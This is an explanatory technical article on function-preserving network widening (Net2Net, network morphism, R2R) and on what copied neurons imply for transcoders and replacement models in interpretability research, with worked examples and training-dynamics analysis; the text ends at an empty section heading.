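# Function-preserving network expansion and what it implies for interpretability replacement models

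## What are network widening, sparse dictionaries and replacement models?

Network widening means adding units to a neural network's layers. The expansion is function-preserving if the larger network gives the same output as the smaller one on every input. A simple way to achieve this, used in a training method called Net2Net, is to copy an existing unit's incoming weights to a new unit and divide the existing unit's outgoing weights between the two.

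Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The units in a network's layers are often hard to understand, so researchers build wider versions of those layers with only a few units active at a time, which may be easier to understand. A sparse dictionary is a large learned set of directions, of which any one input uses only a few. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that imitates a layer. A replacement model is the original network with transcoders, or some other understandable substitute, in place of the layers they imitate.

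### The layer as a sum over neurons

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each one. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers, short for multi-layer perceptron and also known as feed-forward layers, work on each token's vector separately. An MLP layer takes a vector x and returns

y = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + c

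with one term in the sum for each neuron. The incoming weights wᵢ form a vector as long as x, and the dot product wᵢ·x is large when x points strongly along wᵢ, so these weights settle which inputs the neuron responds to. The activation function φ turns the result into the neuron's activation. ReLU, the simplest common choice, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Some such bend is necessary, since without it the whole sum would collapse into a single matrix and extra neurons would buy nothing. The outgoing weights aᵢ are a vector too, and the activation fixes how much of that vector goes into the output. The biases bᵢ and c are constants.

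*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes the same sum in matrix form and treats it as a lookup, in which the layer compares the input with the incoming vectors (the keys) and adds up the outgoing vectors (the values). The number of neurons is typically four times the length of x (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*). In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model used in much of the recent work, x has 2,560 entries and each MLP layer has 10,240 neurons.

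Gemma and most other recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two linear functions of the input, called gate and up. The neuron applies φ to the gate value and multiplies the result by the up value. The layer's output is still a sum over neurons with one outgoing vector each, but every neuron now has two incoming vectors, and its activation can be strongly negative as well as positive.

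When the layer is written as a sum over its neurons, replacing one term a φ(w·x) with ½a φ(w·x) + ½a φ(w·x) adds a neuron without changing the layer's output.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The terms of the sum often have no clear meaning, so a researcher can't interpret the layer neuron by neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron's activation doesn't show which of its several possible causes triggered it, and tracing a computation through many such neurons compounds the ambiguity.

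The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. "Feature" here means a property of the input, such as being written in French. In a sparse dictionary, it means one learned unit, and much of the dispute is about whether the two match. Under the superposition hypothesis, each property has its own direction in the layer's space, but there are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular, so some overlap. Measuring along one direction therefore also picks up a little of the others that overlap with it.

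Sparsity makes this tolerable. Suppose a single number stores two properties, each usually absent, and the network records the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. A ReLU on the number recovers the first, a ReLU on its negative recovers the second, and the scheme fails only when both are present. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general result that, for two features in one dimension, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

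Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that even perpendicular directions produce polysemantic neurons when they are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give a second counterexample, in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs are each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two of the inputs, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. A neuron with several meanings is thus only weak evidence that its layer holds more features than neurons, which is the premise for using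 wider dictionaries.

### Sparse autoencoders

Accept the premise, and the natural move is to look for a larger set of directions than the layer has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for a vector of activations x, which it tries to rebuild from its own features:

fⱼ(x) = ReLU(eⱼ·(x − b) + βⱼ),  x̂ = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ

Feature j has an encoder direction eⱼ, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction dⱼ, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation fⱼ.

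Reconstruction alone would be a trivial goal with so many features available. Two features per coordinate, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, reproduce any x and explain nothing. The training loss therefore has a second term:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

The sum in this term is the L1 penalty, and the constant λ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction error and activation size. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector would lower the penalty without changing the output. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing each decoder vector at length one, while other designs multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector inside the penalty.

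Researchers usually want to control L0, the number of features active on an input. The L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly, and it also biases activations downward, because shrinking an activation lowers the penalty. TopK avoids both problems by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature activations on each input. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets activations below it to zero.

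Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, at sizes from 512 to 131,072 features. Researchers choose the width of a dictionary, so it is not an estimate of how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues stress this point, citing a dictionary of 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active.

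### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a network. It does not describe what an MLP layer does to them, and a path from a feature before the layer to a feature after it still runs through all the original neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, changed the target. Their transcoder receives the layer's input and has to predict the layer's output:

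TC(x) = Σⱼ dⱼ ReLU(eⱼ·x + βⱼ) + b

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ(x)

where zⱼ(x) is the activation of feature j, the ReLU term in the first line. Set this beside the formula for the layer itself. The encoder direction eⱼ stands where the incoming weights wᵢ stood, the decoder direction dⱼ where the outgoing weights aᵢ stood, and φ is ReLU. A transcoder simply is an MLP layer, with more neurons and a pressure to keep most of them silent. For Gemma 3 4B, one public transcoder has about 262,000 features against the layer's 10,240 neurons, and on average 47 of them are active on a token.

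This makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another. Suppose an earlier feature i, with activation zᵢ, has decoder dᵢ, and a later feature j has encoder eⱼ. Along the direct path between the layers, feature i contributes zᵢ (dᵢ·eⱼ) to the input of feature j. Only zᵢ depends on the text, so a researcher can compute dᵢ·eⱼ from the weights alone. The same method shows which tokens in the model's vocabulary contribute most to a feature's input. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that these tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of East European surnames.

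Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the layer's input, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, which is close to a tie. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used TopK and an automated test in which a language model describes a feature and then predicts, from the description, where it is active. In the small model Pythia 160M, with 32 features active, the predictions were right 78.7% of the time for transcoders and 70.2% for SAEs.

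Studies disagree on whether transcoders are as accurate as SAEs at a given sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues found them at least as accurate on three models, but the release of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries, reported that transcoders were strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues note that uneven tuning of the two methods may explain the disagreement.

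### Replacement models and two kinds of error

With a transcoder for every MLP layer, one can run the whole network with readable features in place of its MLP neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) named the result a replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*. This model keeps the original attention layers. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Per-layer transcoders, each tied to a single MLP layer, are a simpler alternative.

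There are two different things one might mean by a good replacement, and Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, keep them apart. Reconstruction is how closely a transcoder's output matches the output of the layer it imitates. The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σₙ ‖yₙ − ŷₙ‖² / Σₙ ‖yₙ − ȳ‖²

Here n indexes the test inputs, ŷₙ is the transcoder's output and ȳ is the mean of the true outputs. A score of zero means a perfect match, and a transcoder that always returned the mean would score one. A transcoder whose outputs are worse than the mean scores above one.

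Replacement is how closely the whole model's predictions survive the substitution. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original probabilities p with the new ones q:

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) ln [p(t)/q(t)]

averaged over positions in the text. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If the original gives one token 90% and another 10%, and the replacement gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23.

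A replacement model can predict poorly even when its transcoder reconstructs well, partly because errors accumulate. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token, but the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so agreement might have been higher on ordinary text. Each layer in a replacement model receives the imperfect output of earlier layers, a kind of input the transcoder was not trained on. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, also notes that small errors compound over layers and denoising steps.

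The set-up affects how much of this shows up in a KL figure. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three set-ups. Researchers can feed each transcoder the original model's clean activations, feed it activations that earlier transcoders have already distorted, or replace a single layer and leave the rest alone. If the replacement computed exactly what each MLP layer computes, all three would give similar results.

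The two measures can also diverge because squared error counts all variance equally, including variance that later layers don't use. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 features for the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output, and an SAE trained to preserve the output and the later activations used two features for it. In a joint report on circuit research from several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe fine-tuning a set of GPT-2 transcoders on the model's predictions. KL fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while FVU barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23.

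Shabalin and Piotrowski used no transcoder. They kept only the most active original neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction on the result. The correction brought KL below that of transcoders, but FVU remained substantially higher.

### The question of the reference

Neither measure shows whether the replacement arrives at its output in the same way as the original, which is what someone interpreting features most wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness. They acknowledge that a transcoder with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function, whose outputs differ from the original's on unfamiliar inputs. To check for this, they perturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction),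 but the discrepancies grew considerably with depth.

Widening increases the difficulty. A transcoder has the form of an MLP layer, so researchers can initialize it from the layer it is meant to explain. Shabalin and Piotrowski do something similar, initializing each encoder direction to that of an original neuron plus 10% random noise. With 262,000 features and 10,240 neurons, about 25 features start from each neuron. After training, features that started from the same neuron may differ, and a researcher may find a separate description for each.

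The neuron may have mixed several things that training then separated. Or the noise may have moved the copies in arbitrary directions, and the sparsity penalty may have been low enough where they ended up for them to stay. FVU and KL cannot distinguish these cases, because an exact widened copy of a layer scores zero on both, however many copies of each neuron it has and however they share the outgoing weights. It is therefore unclear whether the features of such a transcoder reflect the structure of the layer or the way the copies were separated.

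## How can a network be made wider without changing what it computes?

Copying neurons began as a way to save training time. Developers of image classifiers trained each new model from scratch, sometimes for a month, even when it was only a larger version of the last. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) proposed starting the larger network (the student) from the weights of the smaller one (the teacher) so that both compute the same function. Earlier methods for enlarging a trained network added untrained parts, and performance dropped until those parts had adapted. Some methods also froze the old units. Performance doesn't drop when the student starts with the teacher's function, and Chen and colleagues could train all the student's weights from the first step.

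### Net2WiderNet step by step

Net2WiderNet, the widening half of Net2Net, can widen an MLP layer from n neurons to a larger number q. It first assigns each neuron in the new layer a source neuron in the old one. The first n new neurons correspond to the n old ones, in order. Each remaining neuron gets a source chosen at random from the old layer, so the same source may be chosen more than once and some may not be chosen at all.

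The sources determine all the weights. If unit j has source i, then

w′ⱼ = wᵢ,  b′ⱼ = bᵢ,  a′ⱼ = aᵢ / cᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of units with source i, including the original.

The cᵢ units with source i all have the same activation. Together they add

cᵢ · (aᵢ / cᵢ) φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) = aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

to the output, which is what neuron i added before. This argument uses no property of φ and no fact about the data, so the two layers agree on every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set.

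For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights (1, −1), no bias and a single outgoing weight of 6. On the input (3, 1) it computes 3 − 1 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the neuron adds 6 × 2 = 12 to the output. Three copies can replace it, each with the same incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 2. Each copy has activation 2 and adds 4, for a total of 12. If the copies had kept the outgoing weight of 6, they would have added 36. On the input (1, 3), the original and all three copies compute −2, which ReLU turns into zero, so they add nothing.

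When a researcher widens two successive layers by copying neurons, each new weight between them equals the weight between the two original neurons, divided by the number of copies of the sending neuron in the wider network. The number of copies of the receiving neuron doesn't affect the weight, because each copy must receive the same total input as the original.

Some networks need extra rules for copying neurons. Batch normalization, for example, rescales each neuron by a learned multiplier, so a copy must take its multiplier from the same neuron as its weights, or it won't compute the same function as the original. Chen and colleagues worked out such rules by hand for their image network. A transcoder doesn't need them, because widening it only adds neurons between the layer's input and output, which keep their original lengths.

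In practice, the expansion often preserves the network's function only approximately, because Chen and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to the copies when nothing else in training would make them differ.

Net2DeeperNet, the other half of Net2Net, adds layers whose weights form the identity matrix, so each layer passes its input on unchanged. This works with ReLU because applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once. It fails with the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, because a sigmoid layer can't return its input unchanged.

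### Gated neurons and attention heads

A copy of a neuron in a gated MLP needs both the gate vector gᵢ and the up vector uᵢ of its source. The layer returns

y = Σᵢ aᵢ φ(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x)

plus any constant. To replace neuron i with c copies, one gives each copy the same gᵢ and uᵢ and the outgoing vector aᵢ / c. Suppose φ is ReLU, the gate vector is (1, −1), the up vector is (0, −1) and the outgoing weight is 6. On the input (3, 1) the gate value is 2 and the up value is −1, so the activation is −2 and the neuron adds −12. Three copies with outgoing weight 2 add −4 each, which again makes −12.

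Only the outgoing weights may change here. If each copy's gate and up vectors were also divided by three, its activation would be a ninth of the original's, and the three copies together would add −4/3. With a smooth φ, which most gated models use, shrinking the gate vector doesn't scale the activation by a fixed factor, so no outgoing weights could correct for it. Dividing the up vector instead of the outgoing weights would preserve the output, because the neuron is linear in its up vector, but the copies would no longer have the original's incoming weights.

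The rule for attention heads is similar. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) widened transformers by copying whole heads. They kept the weights that determine which tokens a head draws on and what it takes from them, and divided only the weights that write the result back into the token's vector. In both cases, the copies receive the same inputs to the nonlinear step as the original, and the division happens after that step.

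### Adding neurons that contribute nothing

One can also leave the existing neurons unchanged and add new ones whose total contribution is zero. The simplest example is a new neuron with outgoing weights of zero. Its incoming weights can be anything, because its activation never reaches the output.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Network Morphism*, treated the more general problem of changing a network's depth, width, convolution kernel size or a whole subnetwork while preserving its function. They called any such change a network morphism. Painter (2024), in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, explains their widening method, ignoring the nonlinearity. If W is the matrix of incoming weights and A the matrix of outgoing weights, the layer computes AW. New neurons with incoming weights U and outgoing weights V change this to AW + VU, so the function stays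 the same if VU = 0. Wei and colleagues meet this condition by setting either U or V to zero. According to growingnet's *Network Morphism*, a short summary of the method, they zero the matrix with fewer parameters and give the other random values.

With the nonlinearity back in place, setting the incoming weights to zero works only if φ(0) = 0, which is true of ReLU. A sigmoid neuron with zero input has activation ½, so it would add a constant to the output.

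Painter's method, R2R, adds neurons in pairs that have the same incoming weights, which can be anything, and opposite outgoing weights. For example, a pair of ReLU neurons with incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weights 5 and −5 adds 5 − 5 = 0 on the input (3, 1), and the pair cancels on every other input too. R2R leaves all existing weights unchanged, whereas Net2WiderNet has to reduce the outgoing weights of every neuron it copies. Painter designed R2R for networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's values past the following layers and add them in later. The same cancellation works there because the connection adds one member of the pair and subtracts the other.

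Researchers can combine these methods freely, because any combination of *network morphisms* (changes that preserve what a network computes) is also a network morphism. *Efficient Multi-objective Neural Architecture Search via Lamarckian Evolution* (2018) uses network morphisms as the basic moves in an automated search for good network designs.

### Which widenings are possible

*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) describes the only two ways to widen a layer that work for any activation function φ without changing what the network computes. One is to copy a neuron and split its outgoing weights among the copies. The other is to add neurons that cancel, which requires the outgoing weights of all new neurons with the same incoming weights to sum to zero. A new neuron that shares its incoming weights with no other new neuron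 must therefore have outgoing weights of zero, and two that share them form an R2R pair. Neurons with different incoming weights can't cancel one another in general, because φ(w·x) and φ(v·x) have no fixed relation when φ is arbitrary.

The copies' outgoing weights only have to add up to the original's, so three copies can share a weight of 6 as 2 + 2 + 2, 5 + 0.9 + 0.1 or 10 − 4 + 0. Net2WiderNet uses very few of the possible splits. Sareen and colleagues point out that each entry of the outgoing vector can also be split differently. If a neuron has the outgoing vector (6, 3), two copies could each have (3, 1.5), or one could have (6, 0) and the other (0, 3).

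The two units in this last split respond to exactly the same inputs but write in perpendicular directions. The widened layer still matches the original perfectly, but an interpretability researcher who judged units by what they write could take these two for different features. The original layer has only one neuron there, and nothing about that neuron favours this split over any other.

Training can also split a neuron's outgoing weight arbitrarily among copies. Sareen and colleagues trained a student with three neurons to match a teacher with two, using an activation function chosen so that every perfect solution is a widening of the teacher. The student matched the teacher almost perfectly. One of its neurons reproduced one teacher neuron, and the other two were copies of the second, with outgoing weights of 6.62 and 3.38 where the teacher had 10. In a student with ten neurons, eight formed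 two clusters whose outgoing weights summed to the teacher's values of 10 and 8, and the remaining two cancelled each other out. The teacher's weights determined the sum for each cluster but not how the copies divided it.

Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) describe the same freedom for networks with several widened layers in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*. Metanetworks are models that take another network's weights as input and predict something about it, such as its accuracy. When the layers on both sides of a weight grow, the weight becomes a block, with a row for each copy of the receiving neuron and a column for each copy of the sending neuron. The expansion is exact if every row sums to the original weight. With an original weight of 6, three sending copies and two receiving copies, Net2WiderNet makes both rows (2, 2, 2). The rows (6, 0, 0) and (1, 7, −2) are also exact. The paper shows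 that this condition, together with copied biases, covers exactly the widenings in which every hidden neuron is a copy of an original one.

One metanetwork was built to always make the same prediction for a network and its evenly copied version. Its prediction can provably change, however, when someone redistributes the weights within the blocks, even though the network still computes the same function. Similarly, some of what a person sees when reading the weights of individual units may come from how the expansion distributed them.

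The two methods that work with any activation function are a minimum for real networks, because particular activation functions allow others. With ReLU, one can also divide a neuron's incoming weights among new units. ReLU neurons with different incoming weights can also cancel, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z. For example, six neurons with incoming vectors w, −w, v, −v, w + v and −(w + v) contribute nothing if their outgoing weights are 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 and 1.

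### What the copied weights are worth in training

Chen and colleagues tested Net2WiderNet on Inception, an image classifier, using the ImageNet dataset. They made a smaller teacher network by cutting the channels (the units of a convolutional layer) in each Inception module to √0.3, or about 55%, of the standard number. A layer's parameter count scales with its input channels times its output channels, so most layers kept 30% of their parameters. After training the teacher, they widened it to standard size and continued training at about a tenth of the usual initial learning rate.

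Chen and colleagues compared the network widened by copying with one widened by "random padding", in which the new units get random weights, and with a standard network trained from scratch. The copied network learned faster than both and matched the final accuracy of the network trained from scratch. In a separate experiment, they deepened a standard Inception network and reached 78.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record in 2015.

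Painter's comparison on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, also ended nearly level. Painter used deliberately narrow networks, so that the teacher left room for improvement, and obtained these accuracies:

| Starting point of the wider network | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Net2WiderNet | 69.6% |
| Network Morphism | 69.8% |
| R2R | 69.9% |
| Random padding | 70.2% |
| Training from scratch | 69.9% |

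Painter had to remove the network's residual connections to use Net2WiderNet, so the Net2WiderNet figure isn't strictly comparable. Wei and colleagues had reported a slightly better final accuracy for their widening method than for Net2WiderNet on the same dataset, but growingnet notes that this result came from a single run.

The methods differed more in the new units they produced than in accuracy. Painter trained a small network with 16 filters in its first layer, doubled the number of filters, and trained it again. Filters that began as copies often kept their source's orientation and changed only in colour, so a detector of pink and green vertical edges might become a detector of blue and orange ones. Filters added by R2R developed new orientations, though many were noisy. These observations come from pictures of one small network's weights, but they suggest that a copy's starting point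 can limit what it becomes, even after training to convergence.

### When warm-starting a language model pays

Mallik and colleagues studied warm-starting language models, which means starting their training from an existing model's weights. They trained GPT-2-style models with 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters, all with eight layers, so only the width varied. Each model trained on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. Twenty is a common estimate of the best ratio for a fixed computing budget.

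One study compared training from scratch with two kinds of warm start. The first was Net2Net with a small amount of noise. The second, shrink-zero-perturb, does not preserve the function exactly. It multiplies the old weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros and adds random noise to everything. In one expansion from 32 million to 286 million parameters, the final loss was 2.76 without the noise and 2.46 with it.

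In a preliminary comparison, changing the function at the start did no lasting harm, as all the warm-started models returned to the small model's loss within a few steps. Models warm-started with shrink-zero-perturb learned faster than models trained from scratch at sizes up to 1.2 billion parameters, and they consistently did better than Net2Net models in tests up to 610 million parameters.

The benefit depends on the growth factor, which is the new parameter count divided by the old one. Mallik and colleagues estimated the largest growth factor at which a warm start still beats training from scratch. A limit of 1 means that a warm start no longer helps at all. They made the estimates at several points during training, here with 20 tokens per parameter:

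| Model being trained | Method | Limit early in training | Limit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 135 million parameters | Shrink-zero-perturb | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| | Net2Net | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Language model, 287 million parameters | Shrink-zero-perturb | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| | Net2Net | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| MLP on synthetic data, width 384 | Shrink-zero-perturb | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| | Net2Net | 6.4 | 6.2 |

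Some of these estimates are rough. For example, the final limit of 4.2 for the larger language model has a standard deviation of 2.2. It is still clear that Net2Net kept its advantage in plain MLPs, but that training from scratch had caught up with it by the end in both language models.

These figures exclude the compute used to train the small model. When Mallik and colleagues included it, the limit for shrink-zero-perturb in the 287-million-parameter model fell to 1 at the two largest compute budgets. They recommend growing a model by a factor of two, and using a warm start mainly when training on no more than 20 tokens per parameter.

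HyperCloning, a newer function-preserving method, also did worse than shrink-zero-perturb, but the difference was small by the end. In an expansion from 77 million to 287 million parameters, HyperCloning's loss fell from 4.18 at the first measurement to 1.69 at the last, while shrink-zero-perturb's fell from 3.14 to 1.67.

Mallik and colleagues blame the symmetry between copies. When they expanded a model from 14 million to 77 million parameters, the Net2Net model's weight matrices had a lower effective rank (a measure of how many independent directions a matrix uses), as one would expect if many copies had stayed similar. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because shrink-zero-perturb also shrinks the old weights. In the preliminary comparison, simple versions of copying and zero-padding performed about equally well, and both improved with added noise and improved again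 with shrinking. Mallik and colleagues also did not repeat their training runs, so small differences in loss are weak evidence.

The limits on growth don't apply directly to transcoders. A larger language model has to become better than the small one it started from. A transcoder that starts as an exact copy of an MLP layer already has zero reconstruction error, so training only has to make it sparse. A transcoder with about 25 features for each original neuron could therefore benefit from copied weights, even though its growth factor is far above these limits. Copies that stay similar would still be a problem, because the dictionary would have fewer distinct features than its width suggests.

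## Why do copied neurons stay identical, and what drives them apart?

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Two exact copies of a neuron have the same gradients, so they change in the same way and remain copies. They separate only if their gradients or update rules differ.

### Equal copies receive equal updates

Write the layer as y = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), treating the bias as one more incoming weight on an input that is always 1. Let δ be the error signal, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's output on an input x, and let E[·] be the average over the training inputs. The chain rule gives

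gradient for aⱼ = E[δ φ(wⱼ·x)]

gradient for wⱼ = E[(δ·aⱼ) φ′(wⱼ·x) x]

The right-hand side depends on j only through wⱼ and aⱼ. Two copies with equal incoming and outgoing weights therefore have equal gradients, so they remain equal after every step of gradient descent. Random mini-batches don't change this, because both copies are trained on the same batch. The pair can compute only what one neuron with twice the outgoing weights could, so the extra width is never used.

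The widened network may still train differently from the small one. If c identical copies replace a neuron and split its outgoing weights evenly, the gradient on each copy's incoming weights is 1/c of the original neuron's, but the gradient on its outgoing weights is as large as the original's. With 25 copies, plain gradient descent would change the incoming weights at 1/25 the speed and the total outgoing weight at 25 times the speed.

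In *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025) describe a split that removes even this difference. In ReLU networks without biases, they multiply each copy's incoming and outgoing weights by the same coefficient, choosing coefficients whose squares sum to one, such as 0.6 and 0.8 for two copies. They prove that the wide network then follows the small network's whole trajectory under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), so unequal copies can also stay redundant.

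Changing the optimizer doesn't separate the copies by itself. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, computes each step from running averages of past gradients, which are equal for two copies that have always had equal gradients. *SPARKLING* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that Muon, a newer optimizer, also keeps copies identical. Muon makes the directions of a weight matrix's update nearly perpendicular by multiplying the update by a polynomial of its own inner products, which leaves identical columns identical.

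Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove a more general version for networks with several widened layers, where even the individual weights needn't match. Suppose two copies connect to one receiving copy with weights of 4 and 2, and to another with weights of 2 and 4. Both receivers get the same total input, and both senders get the same total error signal in return, so all four weights have the same gradient. The differences between the weights therefore never change, and the copies always behave identically. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, can't separate exact copies because it shrinks both copies' weights by the same factor, although Joudaki and colleagues mention it as a possible exception.

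### What breaks the tie

The most direct way to separate the copies is to add random noise to their weights, as Net2Net does. Independent noise also shifts the copies' average, which changes the layer's output. Adding a perturbation to one copy and subtracting it from the other keeps their average fixed, which avoids most of this change.

Splitting a neuron's outgoing weights unevenly between copies preserves the function exactly. For example, if the outgoing vector is (6, 3), one copy can take two thirds of it, (4, 2), and the other one third, (2, 1). Sareen and colleagues prove that, for such splits in general, each copy's incoming gradient is the original's multiplied by that copy's share. One step of gradient descent therefore moves the first copy's incoming weights twice as far as the second's, along the same line that the original's would have followed.

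Adam largely removes this difference in speed. It divides each weight's step by the root mean square of that weight's recent gradients, so doubling all the gradients leaves the steps almost unchanged. If both copies inherit the original neuron's running averages, their speeds differ until the averages adjust, which takes roughly 20 steps with Yu and colleagues' settings.

Uneven shares also have an effect that Adam doesn't remove. Both copies have the same activation at first, so their outgoing vectors receive the same update. If that update is (0, 1), the vectors (4, 2) and (2, 1) become (4, 3) and (2, 2), which no longer point in the same direction. From the next step on, the copies' incoming gradients depend on different mixtures of the output errors, so they differ in direction too. This can't happen in a layer with a single output, but a transcoder's output is a vector with thousands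 of entries. A split such as (6, 0) and (0, 3) makes the incoming gradients differ in direction from the first step, since each copy's gradient depends only on the error in its own output.

Dropout, which silences randomly chosen neurons at each training step, can separate identical copies without any change to their starting weights. When it silences one copy but not the other, only the active copy receives an update from that input.

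Joudaki and colleagues tested several of these remedies by training a small network, widening it with exact copies of its units, and continuing to train it. They measured how much of each unit's activation could be explained by the average of its group, with a score of 1 meaning perfect copies. The copies stayed together under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but dropout or noise added to the gradients separated them. In plain MLPs, a single step with noise only 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start the separation. Vision transformers also left the copied state after a small perturbation, but they didn't move far from it. To become usefully different, copies therefore need both an initial perturbation and a loss that favours their separation.

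### When separation lowers the loss

Take a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights a. Replace it with two copies at w + εv and w − εv, each with outgoing weights a/2. For small ε,

φ((w ± εv)·x) ≈ φ(w·x) ± ε φ′(w·x)(v·x) + (ε²/2) φ″(w·x)(v·x)²

The terms in ε have opposite signs in the two copies and cancel. The layer's output changes by (ε²/2) a φ″(w·x)(v·x)², and taking the dot product with the error signal gives the effect on the loss:

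change in loss ≈ (ε²/2) vᵀSv,  where S = E[(δ·a) φ″(w·x) x xᵀ]

Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, call S the splitting matrix. S multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a number, the eigenvalue λ. Separating the copies along an eigenvector of length one changes the loss by ε²λ/2, so the loss falls when λ is negative. If all the eigenvalues are positive, every small separation raises the loss, and training pushes the copies back together.

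For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs. The first is always 1, and the second is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. With incoming weights (1, 0), the neuron has the same activation for all three. Suppose its outgoing weight is 1 and the error signal is −1, 2 and −1, so the output should be higher at the two ends and lower in the middle. No small change to this neuron helps, because tilting it towards one end improves that end and worsens the other equally. The splitting matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, −(2/3)φ″(1), with eigenvector (0, 1). If φ curves upward at 1, as a smoothed ReLU does, changing the two copies' incoming weights to (1, ε) and (1, −ε) raises their average activation at both ends without changing it in the middle. The loss falls by (ε²/3)φ″(1).

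Liu and colleagues prove a general form of this result for any number of copies with positive shares. The change in loss has one part from the copies' average movement, usually proportional to ε, and another from their separation, always proportional to ε². The copies therefore mostly move together while the original neuron can still improve. Separation starts to matter when that common movement stalls. Two equal copies then achieve the largest possible decrease in loss for a given small distance by moving in opposite directions along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, and using more copies doesn't reduce the loss further.

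They turned this into a method for growing networks: train until progress stops, split the neurons with the most negative eigenvalues, and repeat. On a toy problem, they grew a network from one neuron to eight. The loss fell most when the split followed the eigenvector, and the method did better than splitting random neurons in random directions. In a network for handwritten digits whose units had to resemble images, the method tended to split blurry units first, each into two similar but clearer ones. This suggests that a negative eigenvalue can mark a unit that averages over different things, although the network's design made this kind of result more likely.

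### ReLU neurons and vector outputs

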